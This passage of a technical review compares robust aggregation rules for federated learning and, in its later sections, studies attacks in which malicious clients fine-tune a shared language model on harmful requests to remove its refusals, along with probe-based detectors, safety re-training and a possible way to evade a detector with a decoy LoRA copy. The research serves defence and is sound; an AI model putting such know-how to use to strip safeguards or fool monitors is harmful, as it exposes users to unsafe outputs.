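Against uninformed attackers, DnC did best by about 12 points. Against informed ones it was among the worst, while the trimmed mean, a much simpler rule, kept 57 percent accuracy. (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr credit Krum with 66.4 percent against uninformed attackers, but that figure leaves out Min-Sum, which brings Krum down to 61.3.)

Min-Max, one of the informed attacks, lowered DnC's accuracy by only 13.8 points, probably because it moves its malicious updates too far from the honest ones. Its limit is the distance between the two honest updates that are farthest apart, so a single unusual writer lets it move the malicious updates far enough out for DnC to find them easily. Min-Sum's stricter limit prevents this.

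### Why it matters what the attacker can see

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr don't explain why informed attackers did so much more damage, but a simplified model of one round suggests a reason. Suppose that 48 honest and 12 malicious clients take part, that each honest update lies a distance R from the average update over all possible clients, and that the differences are spread evenly over many parameters.

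An attacker who sees the honest updates can place all 12 malicious updates at the honest average and move them together in a harmful direction. DnC removes them only when they create more spread than a single honest client does, which in this model happens at a distance of about 0.32R. Below that distance, DnC drops 12 honest updates instead, so the malicious ones make up a quarter of the remaining updates and can shift the result by about 0.08R.

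The damage depends on how large R is relative to the length of the honest average, and R is larger when clients' data differ more. If R is twice that length, the shift is about a sixth as long as the honest average, and the model still moves in the right direction. If R is 15 times that length, the shift is longer than the honest average and can reverse the direction of the update.

An uninformed attacker has to guess the honest average. If the guess is the average of what the 12 malicious devices would honestly have sent, it typically misses the average of the other 48 clients by 0.32R. DnC starts to detect the malicious group at the same distance, so adding any harmful shift to this error exposes the group. These numbers only illustrate the mechanism, because real updates vary more in some directions than in others.

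Based on the model, an uninformed attacker may also be able to achieve more than 12.7 points. An attacker with a fifth of the 3,400 clients could pool the data on all 680 devices, instead of only the dozen or so in the current round, and estimate the average much more accurately. In the model, this would give the attacker nearly nine tenths of the room that an informed attacker has.

### ClippedClustering when clients lack whole classes

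Li and colleagues tested ClippedClustering on CIFAR-10 with their alpha = 0.1 split, in which every client lacks some classes. Five of the 20 clients were again malicious. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Attack | FedSGD, plain average | FedSGD, ClippedClustering | FedAvg, plain average | FedAvg, ClippedClustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.15 | 76.83 | 63.35 | 62.52 |
| Small IPM | 79.44 | 69.53 | 56.89 | 53.31 |
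| Large IPM | 10.00 | 20.06 | 10.00 | 31.24 |
| Sign flipping | 26.48 | 52.37 | 10.00 | 24.31 |
| Label flipping | 67.98 | 64.48 | 51.60 | 50.77 |
| ALIE | 10.00 | 16.84 | 58.89 | 56.51 |
| Noise | 10.00 | 20.28 | 10.00 | 48.55 |

The change is clearest under the large version of inner product manipulation. ClippedClustering's accuracy under this attack fell from about 80 percent when clients held similar data to 20 percent with FedSGD and 31 percent with FedAvg when their data differed. Clipping still limits the length of the malicious vectors, but the honest updates no longer form one clear group that the server can separate from the malicious ones.

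With FedAvg, the defence did not cause most of the lost accuracy in the row without an attack, because a plain average also reached only 63.35 percent. With FedSGD, ClippedClustering lowered accuracy by more than 4 points even though every client was honest, probably because the server still discards the smaller group in every round.

ClippedClustering did better than a plain average against the attacks that ruin a plain average, and slightly worse in most other cases. A server operator who doesn't know which attack to expect might prefer it, but 24 percent accuracy on ten classes is no more useful in practice than 10 percent. Under sign flipping with FedAvg, two older rules, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, reached 48.60 and 47.95 percent accuracy, about twice that of ClippedClustering. Both fell below 20 percent under the large version of inner product manipulation.

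ClippedClustering resisted the attacks much better on MNIST, with the same alpha and share of malicious clients. With FedAvg, its accuracy was at least 93 percent under every attack except the large version of inner product manipulation, where it was 81.08 percent. With FedSGD, it stayed above 84 percent under every attack except noise, which reduced it to 10.07 percent. Li and colleagues note that updates usually vary less on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, and this would make malicious updates easier to distinguish from honest ones. A rule that passes a test on handwritten digits may therefore fail on photographs, even if the classes are divided just as unevenly among clients.

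Small differences in these results may be due to chance. On the CIFAR-10 split with FedSGD, centred clipping reached 53.44 percent accuracy without an attack, but 80.23 percent under the small version of inner product manipulation. That attack seems unlikely to have raised accuracy by 27 points, so the first figure probably reflects an unlucky run. Li and colleagues give one accuracy figure for each combination, whereas Shejwalkar and Houmansadr averaged their results over three runs.

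### Rules that fail without an attacker

Some older rules failed on this split even when all the clients were honest. With FedSGD on CIFAR-10, Krum and the coordinate-wise median both ended at 10.00 percent accuracy, the level of random guessing, and the geometric median ended at 17.09 percent. When the clients' data were similar, the three rules had reached between 63 and 79 percent. Krum uses a single client's update in each round, and the model can't learn to recognise a class, such as frogs, from a client that has no images of it.

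Krum had no accuracy left to lose, so its attack impact on this task can't be above zero.

Some of these rules were more accurate under attack. With FedAvg on CIFAR-10, Krum's accuracy rose from 27.09 percent without an attack to 47.36 percent under ALIE. On MNIST, the geometric median's accuracy rose from 46.64 to 96.44 percent. This is probably because ALIE's malicious updates lie close to the honest average, so a rule whose output is at or near them represents the honest clients better than any single honest update does.

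### When accuracy hides the damage

Li and colleagues also ran their adaptive attack on ClippedClustering with the uneven split. With FedSGD, training diverged on both datasets once 15 percent of clients (three of 20) were malicious. With FedAvg, training didn't converge when more than 15 percent were malicious.

Accuracy didn't always fall when the loss rose. In the MNIST test with FedSGD and three malicious clients, the loss rose to 100,000 after 4,000 rounds, the highest value Li and colleagues plotted, but the model still classified 92 percent of test images correctly. Accuracy counts only whether the model's top answer is right, whereas the loss also depends on how much probability the model gives to the correct answer.

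Assuming the usual cross-entropy loss, if the model's top answer among ten classes is right, its probability is at least one tenth, so that image adds at most 2.3 to the total loss. Nearly all of the loss must therefore come from the 8 percent of images that the model got wrong, with an average of at least 1.25 million each, which means the model was extremely confident in its mistakes. This would matter to anyone who uses its probabilities, for example to decide which cases a person should check, but attack impact alone does not measure it.

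### Both rules in one benchmark

The FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 results come from different models, splits and attacks, so they can't show which rule is better. In *Blades*, Li and colleagues tested both rules in the same setting. They divided CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, among 60 clients and varied the share of malicious clients from zero to 40 percent. They also used sensor readings from the phones of 30 volunteers, treating each volunteer as one client.

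In most of these tests the clients held similar data. Even then, DnC with FedAvg on Fashion MNIST couldn't withstand sign flipping by three of the 60 clients (5 percent). Shejwalkar and Houmansadr had missed this weakness in their original tests of DnC, which used only clients that send gradients. ClippedClustering withstood most of the attacks with FedAvg and lost little accuracy.

*Blades* doesn't explain why so few clients could defeat DnC. One possible reason is that the malicious updates point in different directions, because each sign-flipping client trains in the wrong direction on its own data for 20 steps. DnC searches along only one direction, so it could remove the largest malicious update and keep the others.

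To test clients with different data, *Blades* varied alpha on CIFAR-10 under the ALIE attack, which became much more effective at alpha = 0.1. The phone data also differ naturally between volunteers, but most rules did better on that data than on CIFAR-10. Every volunteer performed the same six activities, such as walking and sitting, so no client was missing a whole class. Li and colleagues suggest that the task is also simpler.

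The clearest direct comparison comes from a test of ALIE on CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Malicious clients | Plain average | DnC | ClippedClustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86.05 | 85.84 | 85.76 |
| 15% | 82.89 | 81.45 | 82.25 |
| 20% | 73.50 | 68.63 | 73.19 |

Neither rule beat a plain average at any of these shares. *Blades* reports a spread of less than one point for each figure, so DnC's deficit of almost 5 points at 20 percent is unlikely to be chance, while ClippedClustering and the plain average are effectively tied. The paper doesn't report the number of runs. It also doesn't state whether clients held similar data in this test, so the table can't show how much of the damage came from differences between clients.

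Some apparent failures of an aggregation rule may come from a model that is unstable in training. Four of the six rules failed against a noise attack on Fashion MNIST with only 10 percent malicious clients, partly because the attack made the honest clients' own gradients explode. Two standard techniques, gradient clipping and batch normalisation, made training stable again.

### Attackers who never communicate

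*XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) tested a version of ClippedClustering, but not DnC, against attackers who act alone. Each malicious client knows only its own data and the shared models it has received. It trains honestly, then shrinks all the weights of its local model towards zero by an amount based on how much the shared model has changed in earlier rounds.

The attackers don't need to coordinate. They all start each round from the same shared model, so their local models are nearly alike, and shrinking each one pushes the shared model in nearly the same direction.

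In most of the *XFED* tests, clients held similar data and 20 percent of them were malicious. On MNIST, the attack reduced accuracy under the clustering rule from 94.1 to 14.0 percent. When Mouri and colleagues made the clients' data more uneven, the attack's impact on this rule stayed about the same. The rule had already failed on similar data, so the test could show little further effect from uneven data.

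The main comparison included one dataset with natural differences between clients, the same volunteers' phone data that *Blades* used. With six malicious clients out of 30, accuracy under the clustering rule fell from 97.1 to 52.8 percent. The simpler rules it was designed to improve on again did better. Accuracy under Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median stayed above 81 percent against every attack tested on them.

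These results may not apply to the original ClippedClustering. Mouri and colleagues used a fixed clipping threshold instead of the median of past lengths, and k-means instead of agglomerative clustering. They also describe the server as clipping and grouping whole local models, whereas the original rule works on gradients or on changes to the model. This matters for this attack because shrinking all of a model's weights by the same proportion leaves the model's direction unchanged, but the change from the shared model would point towards zero and might stand out.

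### When a plain average does better

Peng and colleagues claim that plain averaging can beat robust rules when attackers poison labels. Separate label-flipping tests by Li and colleagues support this claim on CIFAR-10 but not on MNIST.

On the uneven CIFAR-10 split with FedSGD, the plain average reached 67.98 percent accuracy, more than any of the eight robust rules. Krum, the trimmed mean and both medians performed at the level of random guessing. With FedAvg, only centred clipping beat the plain average, by less than a point. On MNIST, though, ClippedClustering beat the plain average by 5.8 points with FedSGD and by 7.7 with FedAvg.

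By contrast, when clients had similar CIFAR-10 data and used FedAvg, the coordinate-wise median beat the plain average by more than 8 points. The advantage of averaging in these tests therefore depends on the clients having different data.

A likely reason is that a label-flipping client still trains normally, so its update is usually about as long as an honest one and can't dominate an average. Filtering then brings little benefit, and mistakenly removing honest updates can do more harm than the attack.

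Plain averaging still isn't safe in general. On the same CIFAR-10 split, its accuracy fell to 10 percent under noise and under the large version of inner product manipulation. It suits a server that can be sure attackers will change only their data, for example because the training software on each device is hard to tamper with.

### How many clients an attacker could control

Most of the results above assume that between 5 and 25 percent of clients are malicious, but researchers disagree about whether that is realistic. According to Li and colleagues, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2022) that the share in practice is usually tiny, such as 0.01 percent, because hacking many devices at once is expensive. Cao and Gong countered in *MPAF* (2022) that an attacker can add fake clients run on simulators or hijacked devices.

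In a system of a million phones, 0.01 percent is 100 phones and 20 percent is 200,000. If 100 of the phones are malicious and the server draws 500 per round, about 95 percent of rounds contain no malicious client. An attacker using fake clients would need to add 250,000 of them to the million real ones to reach a 20 percent share.

Mouri and colleagues point out that fake clients would have to pass the server's checks on its clients. They consider malware that infects real phones and then works independently more plausible, and they reject the conclusion that plain averaging protects real systems well enough. But the smallest malicious share they tested was 1 percent, 100 times the 0.01 percent in the argument they reject. Their results support the undisputed point that plain averaging is weak against large attacks.

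The argument about tiny shares also depends on the number of clients. If 20 hospitals train a model together, one compromised hospital is 5 percent of the clients, and three are enough to reach the share at which the adaptive attack made ClippedClustering diverge. Mouri and colleagues consider coordinated attacks on such groups unrealistic because hospitals are harder to break into than phones. But independent malware would have to get past the same security, and most of their experiments simulate groups of 30 to 100 clients that all take part in every round.

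The worst FEMNIST result requires an attacker who controls hundreds of the 3,400 devices and can read honest clients' updates before sending malicious ones. Sign flipping required only five of 20 clients, and no knowledge of the other clients or the aggregation rule, to cut the accuracy of ClippedClustering with FedAvg to 24 percent on the uneven CIFAR-10 split.

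## What happens when clients fine-tune a language model together

Clients can also use federated learning to fine-tune a language model that a developer has already trained, for example to make it better at answering medical questions. The developer has usually trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and malicious clients can try to remove these refusals rather than lower the model's accuracy.

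### Training a small addition to a large model

Researchers call this further training fine-tuning. A language model has billions of parameters, so training all of them and uploading the changes in each round would take every client a lot of time, computation and bandwidth. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains only a small number of parameters and keeps the rest fixed.

The most common method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Much of a language model consists of large matrices of weights. For a matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, the client leaves $W$ unchanged and trains two thin matrices, $A$ with $m$ rows and $B$ with $n$ rows, which have only $k$ columns each. The model then uses

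$$W + AB^\top$$

in place of $W$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it has 16.8 million entries. With $k = 8$, $A$ and $B$ together have 65,536, about 0.4 percent as many.

In each round, every client receives the current $A$ and $B$, trains them on its own data and sends back the change. The server combines these changes as in FedAvg, so it can use DnC or ClippedClustering without modification.

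The rules then compare the clients' changes to $A$ and $B$, which may not reflect how each client changes the model. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are single numbers, and one client arrives at $A = B = 1$ while another arrives at $A = B = -1$. Both clients change the model in the same way, because the product $AB$ is 1 for both. But the two pairs point in opposite directions, and their average, $A = B = 0$, has no effect on the model. Such extreme cases are unlikely because all clients start each round from the same $A$ and $B$.

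### An attack that task accuracy doesn't reveal

Malicious clients try to remove the refusals by training on harmful requests paired with answers that comply. They otherwise follow the protocol, and they don't need to see other clients' updates or know which aggregation rule the server uses. This makes the attack a form of data poisoning, like label flipping.

Researchers usually measure the damage by the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer from the model. They use an automated judge, often another language model, to identify harmful answers, so the figures are approximate.

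In *PEFT-as-an-Attack! Jailbreaking Language Models during Federated Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Li, Ngai and colleagues (2024) studied this attack on four models: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct. The team included all three inventors of ClippedClustering. They simulated 15 clients, up to five of them malicious, and all 15 took part in every round. The honest clients trained on either multiple-choice questions from medical exams (MedQA) or math problems (MetaMathQA).

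Before fine-tuning, every model had an attack success rate below 4 percent. With malicious clients, the rate exceeded 70 percent within 20 rounds in most of the LoRA tests. With two methods that train far fewer parameters than LoRA, it typically ended between 40 and 60 percent, but these methods were less useful to the honest clients and sometimes made the model worse at medical questions.

### DnC and ClippedClustering on medical and maths questions

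Li and colleagues tested the aggregation rules on Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct with LoRA. Three of the 15 clients were malicious, and training lasted 20 rounds. Depending on the run, the 12 honest clients all held medical questions, all held maths questions, or were split evenly between the two. AdvBench and JailbreakBench are standard sets of harmful requests. All figures are percentages.

| Honest clients' data | Rule | MedQA accuracy | MetaMathQA accuracy | Attack success, AdvBench | Attack success, JailbreakBench |
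|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | 56.9 | 80.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Medical | Plain average | 64.5 | 71.1 | 83.5 | 86.0 |
| Medical | DnC | 63.6 | 79.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Medical | ClippedClustering | 63.7 | 79.5 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| Maths | Plain average | 26.2 | 83.5 | 49.5 | 36.1 |
| Maths | DnC | 42.4 | 82.8 | 85.5 | 85.4 |
| Maths | ClippedClustering | 53.0 | 81.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Half medical, half maths | Plain average | 59.5 | 82.8 | 77.5 | 77.4 |
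| Half medical, half maths | DnC | 52.0 | 83.2 | 82.5 | 87.7 |
| Half medical, half maths | ClippedClustering | 61.1 | 81.3 | 81.0 | 88.3 |

When all honest clients held medical questions, DnC and ClippedClustering both stopped the attack almost completely. The model trained with plain averaging complied with most harmful requests, while the one trained with DnC complied with hardly any. Their medical accuracy was similar, at 64.5 percent for plain averaging and 63.6 percent for DnC, so checking only medical accuracy would not have revealed the difference.

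DnC and ClippedClustering both failed when half the honest clients held maths questions. Their attack success rates were slightly higher than the plain average's, though each figure seems to come from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance. The coordinate-wise median and the geometric median failed in all three settings, with attack success rates of at least 30 percent.

Li and colleagues conclude that DnC and ClippedClustering struggle when clients hold very different data. The results for ClippedClustering support this well, since it stopped the attack in both tests with similar data and failed only in the test with mixed data. DnC, however, also failed when all the honest clients held maths questions. The attack success rate on AdvBench was 85.5 percent with DnC, compared with 49.5 percent with a plain average. Differences between clients' data may make DnC's task harder,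 but they can't be the only reason it fails.

The mixed test also covers only one case of differing client data, with one model, two very different subjects and an even split. It doesn't show how much clients' data must differ before ClippedClustering fails.

### What the accuracy figures suggest about the failures

Li and colleagues don't report which clients each rule removed, but DnC may have often dropped medical clients in the mixed test. That would explain why medical accuracy ended at 52.0 percent, lower than before fine-tuning, while maths accuracy rose. If the server drops three honest clients in a round and keeps all three malicious ones, the malicious share of the average rises from 20 to 25 percent.

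That could also explain part of DnC's poor result on maths questions alone, though a change from 20 to 25 percent seems small for such a large rise in attack success. ClippedClustering stopped the attack in the same setting, so the malicious updates probably did differ from the honest ones in direction. But DnC also takes length into account, so a few unusually long honest updates could have determined the direction of greatest spread. No published measurement tests this explanation.

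ClippedClustering splits the updates into two groups and keeps the larger one. This could let malicious updates through in the mixed test if the widest gap lies between medical and maths clients. The three malicious clients would then join one side, making a larger group of nine, a third of them malicious. The server probably didn't always drop the same six honest clients, because the model improved in both subjects, by 4.2 points in medicine and 1.3 in maths. The medical and maths clients may have taken turns in the larger group, or the server may have split off only a few clients and averaged the rest.

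(The paper prints slightly different changes in medical accuracy for the mixed test. They match a starting accuracy of 54.5 percent, not the 56.9 percent that it gives for the base model.)

### Tests with ordinary conversations

A few months earlier, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) had found in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* that DnC and five other rules gave little protection against a similar attack. They taught Llama2-7B to follow instructions. Unlike the chat models Li and colleagues used, it hadn't already had safety training, so the attack mainly stopped it from learning to refuse.

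Seven of the ten clients were honest and three were malicious. The honest clients' data consisted of conversations between people and chatbots from either LMSYS-Chat or WildChat. The server drew three clients in each of 100 rounds.

*Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on two newer models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with the same numbers of clients and rounds. Both teams measured safety with MD-Judge, a language model that classifies answers to harmful requests as safe or unsafe. The table shows the percentage of safe answers, so higher is better. The malicious clients used the same public dataset in all these tests.

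| Model | Honest clients' data | Plain average, no attack | Plain average, attack | DnC, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | LMSYS-Chat | 66.15 | 25.96 | 25.38 |
| Llama2-7B | WildChat | 43.27 | 12.31 | 7.12 |
| Llama3.1-8B | LMSYS-Chat | 75.77 | 14.81 | 16.92 |
| Llama3.1-8B | WildChat | 53.85 | 7.88 | 6.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LMSYS-Chat | 96.15 | 44.23 | 67.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | WildChat | 95.00 | 37.69 | 64.62 |

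DnC made almost no difference on the two Llama models, but it recovered nearly half of the lost safety on Qwen2.5-7B. Tao and colleagues got a similar result on Qwen2.5-7B with a second malicious dataset. Multi-Krum and FLAME also worked better on Qwen than on Llama3.1-8B. Results on one model therefore don't reliably predict how well a rule will work on another. Neither team tested ClippedClustering.

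As in the medical test, the attack barely changed ordinary measures of quality. With LMSYS-Chat, the helpfulness score of Llama2-7B fell only from 4.19 to 4.14 out of 10. On Llama3.1-8B, two malicious clients out of ten were enough to cut the share of safe answers from 75.77 to 20.77 percent, while the helpfulness score rose slightly.

In the table's tests, all the honest clients used the same collection of conversations, so large differences between their data can't explain DnC's failure on the Llama models. The small number of clients per round may be part of the reason. DnC has only three updates per round from which to judge what is normal, and malicious clients send most of them in about 18 percent of rounds.

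Ye and colleagues repeated their experiment with 50 and 100 clients, again with 30 percent of them malicious. With DnC, the model still gave safe answers only about 13 and 15 percent of the time, compared with about 55 percent without an attack.

Existing defences sometimes helped more than the 4 percentage points given as the maximum in the paper's abstract. Krum improved the MD-Judge score by 5.4 points in one test, and in another, DnC gained 15 points on a simpler measure that checks the answers for certain phrases. Even so, every defence left the model far less safe than it would have been without an attack.

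### Do malicious updates look like honest ones?

Ye and colleagues attribute the failures to a similarity between what honest and malicious clients teach the model. Honest clients teach it to answer ordinary questions in detail, and malicious clients teach it to answer harmful questions in detail. Since both kinds of training favor direct, thorough answers, the resulting updates may be hard to tell apart. In the conference version of *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2025) contrast this with label flipping, in which a client that labels cats as dogs works directly against the honest clients. The contrast is plausible, but they offer it as an illustration, not a measurement.

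In one experiment, they used two clients for each of three honest datasets and two for each of two malicious ones. In round 100, they computed the cosine similarity between every pair of updates and found no clear groups. They also examined how much weight DnC, Krum and two other rules gave each client. None of the four excluded all the malicious clients, and Krum gave no weight to two honest ones.

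This is direct evidence that the rules couldn't sort the clients, but it comes from one round at the end of training. By then the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was near its lowest. The model may also have learnt to comply already, leaving malicious clients less to change. The updates could have been easier to separate in the first few rounds, when the attack does much of its damage. The experiment also had no comparison in which all the honest clients held similar data, so it can't show how much the differences in their data contributed to the failure.

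The mixed test by Li and colleagues shows that ClippedClustering failed when honest clients had different tasks. Malicious updates may have resembled those of honest clients with an unusual task, but this is a conjecture, because the paper reports no distances, cosine similarities or removal rates.

Tao and colleagues found evidence that malicious updates can be recognised. They trained a linear classifier, or probe, on LoRA updates they had labelled as honest or malicious. The probe uses only the changes to one of the two LoRA matrices in the model's first layer, scaled to the same length so that only their direction matters.

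When three of the ten clients fine-tuning Llama3.1-8B were malicious, the basic version, which checks each client's final update in a round, caught every malicious update and wrongly flagged 2.5 to 7.5 percent of honest ones. A stronger version made no mistakes in the same setting.

A probe can detect malicious updates that a comparison between updates misses, because it learns from training which direction separates them from honest ones. Suppose each update has 10,000 parameters and consists of random noise with a total length of 1, plus a small shift along one direction, 0.05 for malicious clients and −0.05 for honest ones. The shift raises the cosine similarity between two malicious updates by only 0.0025, while chance moves it by about 0.01, so a table of similarities would show no groups. DnC would probably miss the shift too, because ten updates spread out far more along other directions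 by chance. A probe that has learnt the direction of the shift can easily separate the two kinds of client, because they are 0.1 apart along it and noise moves each update by only about 0.01.

This example reconciles the two findings, but no one has shown that real LoRA updates behave this way. It's also unclear whether the probe detects harmful training or just unfamiliar data. Tao and colleagues trained and tested it on different samples from the same datasets, and each test had only one kind of honest data. They didn't try it on an honest client with an unusual task, such as a medical client among general chat users.

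### Newer filters and what their tests leave out

Tao and colleagues used the probe to give suspicious clients less weight. In both LMSYS-Chat tests in the table, their stronger version restored the share of safe answers to about what it was without an attack, reaching 77.12 percent on Llama3.1-8B and 96.92 percent on Qwen2.5-7B. However, the server needs labelled examples of malicious updates before training begins. Tao and colleagues also expect a probe trained for one model to work poorly on another, and they require every client to start from the same random LoRA values used to produce the probe's training data.

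In the stronger version, each client trains a second LoRA copy, separate from the shared model, which the server uses only to detect attacks. This creates a more serious weakness, because a malicious client could train the copy on harmless data and use harmful data only for its real update. The tests didn't include an attacker who does this.

Other recent defences have mostly been tested against different attacks. *FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) filters clients by how they change a small set of parameters that rescale the model's internal signals. With 200 clients, 40 percent of them malicious, the filter beat six other defences on three types of language model, whether the clients' data was similar or different. But the malicious clients trained the models to predict wrong words, and the main metric was perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that answers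 harmful requests fluently could still have low perplexity. The tests also exclude attackers who imitate the pattern of honest clients' changes.

*Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) looks for inconsistent LoRA updates by modelling relations among several clients at once, rather than only between pairs. It reports 1.21 percent higher accuracy than existing defences in sorting news articles and questions by topic, a task that involves no refusals. *Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning for LLMs via Collaborative Alignment* (2026) compares similar and different tasks among honest clients, with one contaminated client out of ten, but the tasks consist of copying sequences of symbols.

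*FedDetox* (2026) measures refusals, but it studies clients who unknowingly hold harmful text. Training on such text made a small Qwen model answer more unsafe requests, raising the share to 44.0 percent. The proposed filter runs on each client's device and removes harmful examples before training. The filter can help honest clients, but a malicious client could switch it off.

None of these newer studies repeats the test in which ClippedClustering failed, where honest clients were split between different subjects and attackers targeted refusals. The evidence for that failure still comes from one small model released in 2024.

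### Safety training after fine-tuning

The server can also leave the malicious updates in and repair the finished model by training it again on examples of safe answers. It then doesn't have to tell malicious clients from honest ones.

Li and colleagues tested this on medical questions over 14 rounds. Malicious clients took part in only about the first five rounds, but they raised the attack success rate to as much as 57 percent on AdvBench and 65 percent on JailbreakBench. The rate hardly changed in the next rounds, when only honest clients took part, so ordinary fine-tuning didn't undo the damage. Training only on safety examples in the last few rounds brought the rate below 10 percent.

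The abstract describes a significant loss of accuracy on the target task, but LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy on medical questions, the task it had trained for, fell by at most 3 percent. Its accuracy on maths questions, which weren't part of the training, fell by 20 percent.

Ye and colleagues found much smaller drawbacks. Their server trained the final model for 500 steps on 1,000 examples. In the Llama2-7B test with LMSYS-Chat, the share of safe answers rose from 25.96 percent to 44.23 percent with examples from an existing dataset, 84.23 percent with examples from another language model, and 72.88 percent with examples from the model under repair. Examples from another language model made the model safer than it had been without an attack and raised its helpfulness score slightly, from 4.14 to 4.23. The score fell to 3.73 when the model supplied its own examples.

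Repairing the model with examples from another model also did not lower its score on a programming test. The attacked model solved 14.63 percent of the problems before the repair and 17.68 percent afterwards, while a model that was not attacked solved 17.07 percent.

One likely reason helpfulness fell less in Ye and colleagues' study is that they mixed ordinary questions and helpful answers into the safety examples to preserve it. Li and colleagues used a dataset made for safety training. The two studies also used different models and tasks, so comparing them doesn't show how much the mixture mattered.

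After this repair, the choice of aggregation rule made little difference. Ye and colleagues applied the repair to models trained with a plain average, DnC and five other rules, and all seven then gave safe answers between 82 and 88 percent of the time. Neither study tested attackers who design their updates to survive the safety training.

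## Repairs for heterogeneous data, and what they cost

Safety training repairs a finished language model without changing the aggregation rule. Other repairs act earlier. They change the updates before the server filters them, change the filter, or give the server a reliable reference to compare the updates with.

### Mixing updates before filtering

Karimireddy and colleagues tested their mimic attack with 25 clients, five of which copied an honest client's update. Under this attack, Krum's accuracy fell from 90.4 percent when the clients held similar data to 37.3 percent when their data differed. The coordinate-wise median fell from 90.8 to 64.3 percent and the geometric median from 92.9 to 78.9 percent, while a plain average stayed near 93 percent.

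Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing as a remedy. The server randomly divides the updates into buckets of $s$, averages each bucket, and applies an existing aggregation rule to the averages.

Suppose four honest clients send −3, −1, 1 and 3. The squared difference between two of these numbers is 13.3 on average. The server can pair them in three ways and average each pair, which gives −2 and 2, −1 and 1, or 0 and 0. The squared difference between the two averages is then 16, 4 or 0, with a mean of 6.7, half the original. In general, averaging updates in buckets of $s$ divides the average squared difference by $s$.

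Suppose the fourth client is malicious and sends −30 instead of 3. The median of the four numbers is −2, close to the honest average of −1. If the server first averages −30 with −3 and −1 with 1, it gets −16.5 and 0, and their median is −8.25. The other two pairings give the same result, which is also the plain average of all four numbers. The malicious client now contaminates half of the values going into the median instead of a quarter, so the median no longer protects the model.

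Bucketing therefore suits servers that face few malicious clients. Karimireddy and colleagues choose the bucket size $s$ so that the share of contaminated buckets stays below what the aggregation rule can tolerate, which in their proof is one half for the geometric median and one quarter for Krum. If 5 percent of clients are malicious, each bucket can hold up to nine updates for the geometric median and four for Krum. At 20 percent, each can hold two for the geometric median but only one for Krum, which means no mixing.

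Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tried this kind of mixing on FEMNIST with 20 percent malicious clients. They used resampling, an earlier version of bucketing in which one update can go into several averages. Karimireddy and colleagues report that resampling and bucketing perform identically. The table shows the largest attack impact on each rule, in percentage points. Bulyan combines Krum with the trimmed mean.

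| Rule | Attacker sees honest updates | Same, with resampling | Attacker doesn't see them | Same, with resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DnC | 79.3 | 80.5 | 12.7 | 79.1 |
| Krum | 30.0 | 64.0 | 8.0 | 63.6 |
| Bulyan | 41.0 | 81.7 | 40.5 | 49.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 29.7 | 81.2 | 25.2 | 80.6 |

Resampling made the worst case worse for every rule. DnC lost its only advantage on this dataset, its resistance to attackers who can't see the honest updates. Some individual attacks became weaker. When attackers saw the honest updates, the impact of Min-Sum on DnC fell from 79.3 to 45.9 points, but the impact of Min-Max rose from 13.8 to 80.5, so an attacker would switch to Min-Max.

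Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute the damage to the larger number of malicious updates that the rule has to process. If each average combines two updates and a fifth of the updates are malicious, about 36 percent of the averages, or 22 out of 60, contain at least one malicious update. If DnC still drops only 12, at least ten contaminated averages remain.

Nearest-neighbour mixing avoids some of this contamination by choosing which updates to combine. Allouah and colleagues replace each update with the average of its $n - m$ nearest neighbours, including itself, where $n$ is the number of clients and $m$ the number of malicious ones. A malicious update is left out of an honest update's average if it lies further from that update than all the other honest updates do.

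The method works well on the earlier five-client example, where DnC and ClippedClustering both did worse than a plain average. With $m = 1$, each update is averaged with all the others except the one furthest from it.

| Client | Update | Furthest update | Update after mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (1, 3) | (−1, −3) | (1, 0) |
| Honest | (1, −3) | (1, 3) | (0.5, −1.5) |
| Honest | (1.2, 0) | (−1, −3) | (1, 0) |
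| Honest | (0.8, 0) | (−1, −3) | (1, 0) |
| Malicious | (−1, −3) | (1, 3) | (0.5, −1.5) |

ClippedClustering now keeps the three identical updates and returns (1, 0), the honest average. DnC drops one of the other two updates and returns (0.875, −0.375), which is 0.40 from the honest average instead of 1.58.

The example is favourable because (1, 3) is honest. If it had been the malicious update, the server would have received the same five vectors and ClippedClustering would have returned the same (1, 0), 1.58 away from the right answer. Mixing can't remove the error floor, and it requires an estimate of $m$, which ClippedClustering otherwise doesn't need.

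### Reducing noise over time

With client momentum, each client sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one:

$$m_t = \alpha g_t + (1-\alpha)\,m_{t-1}$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient in round $t$, $m_t$ is what the client sends, and $\alpha$ is the weight given to the newest gradient. If the noise is independent across rounds, its variance in $m_t$ eventually falls to $\alpha/(2-\alpha)$ of its variance in $g_t$, or about 5 percent for $\alpha = 0.1$.

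Momentum helps against attacks such as ALIE, which shift the model slightly in the same direction in every round. Noise makes the shift hard to detect in any single round, but momentum averages over rounds, which shrinks the noise and leaves the shift.

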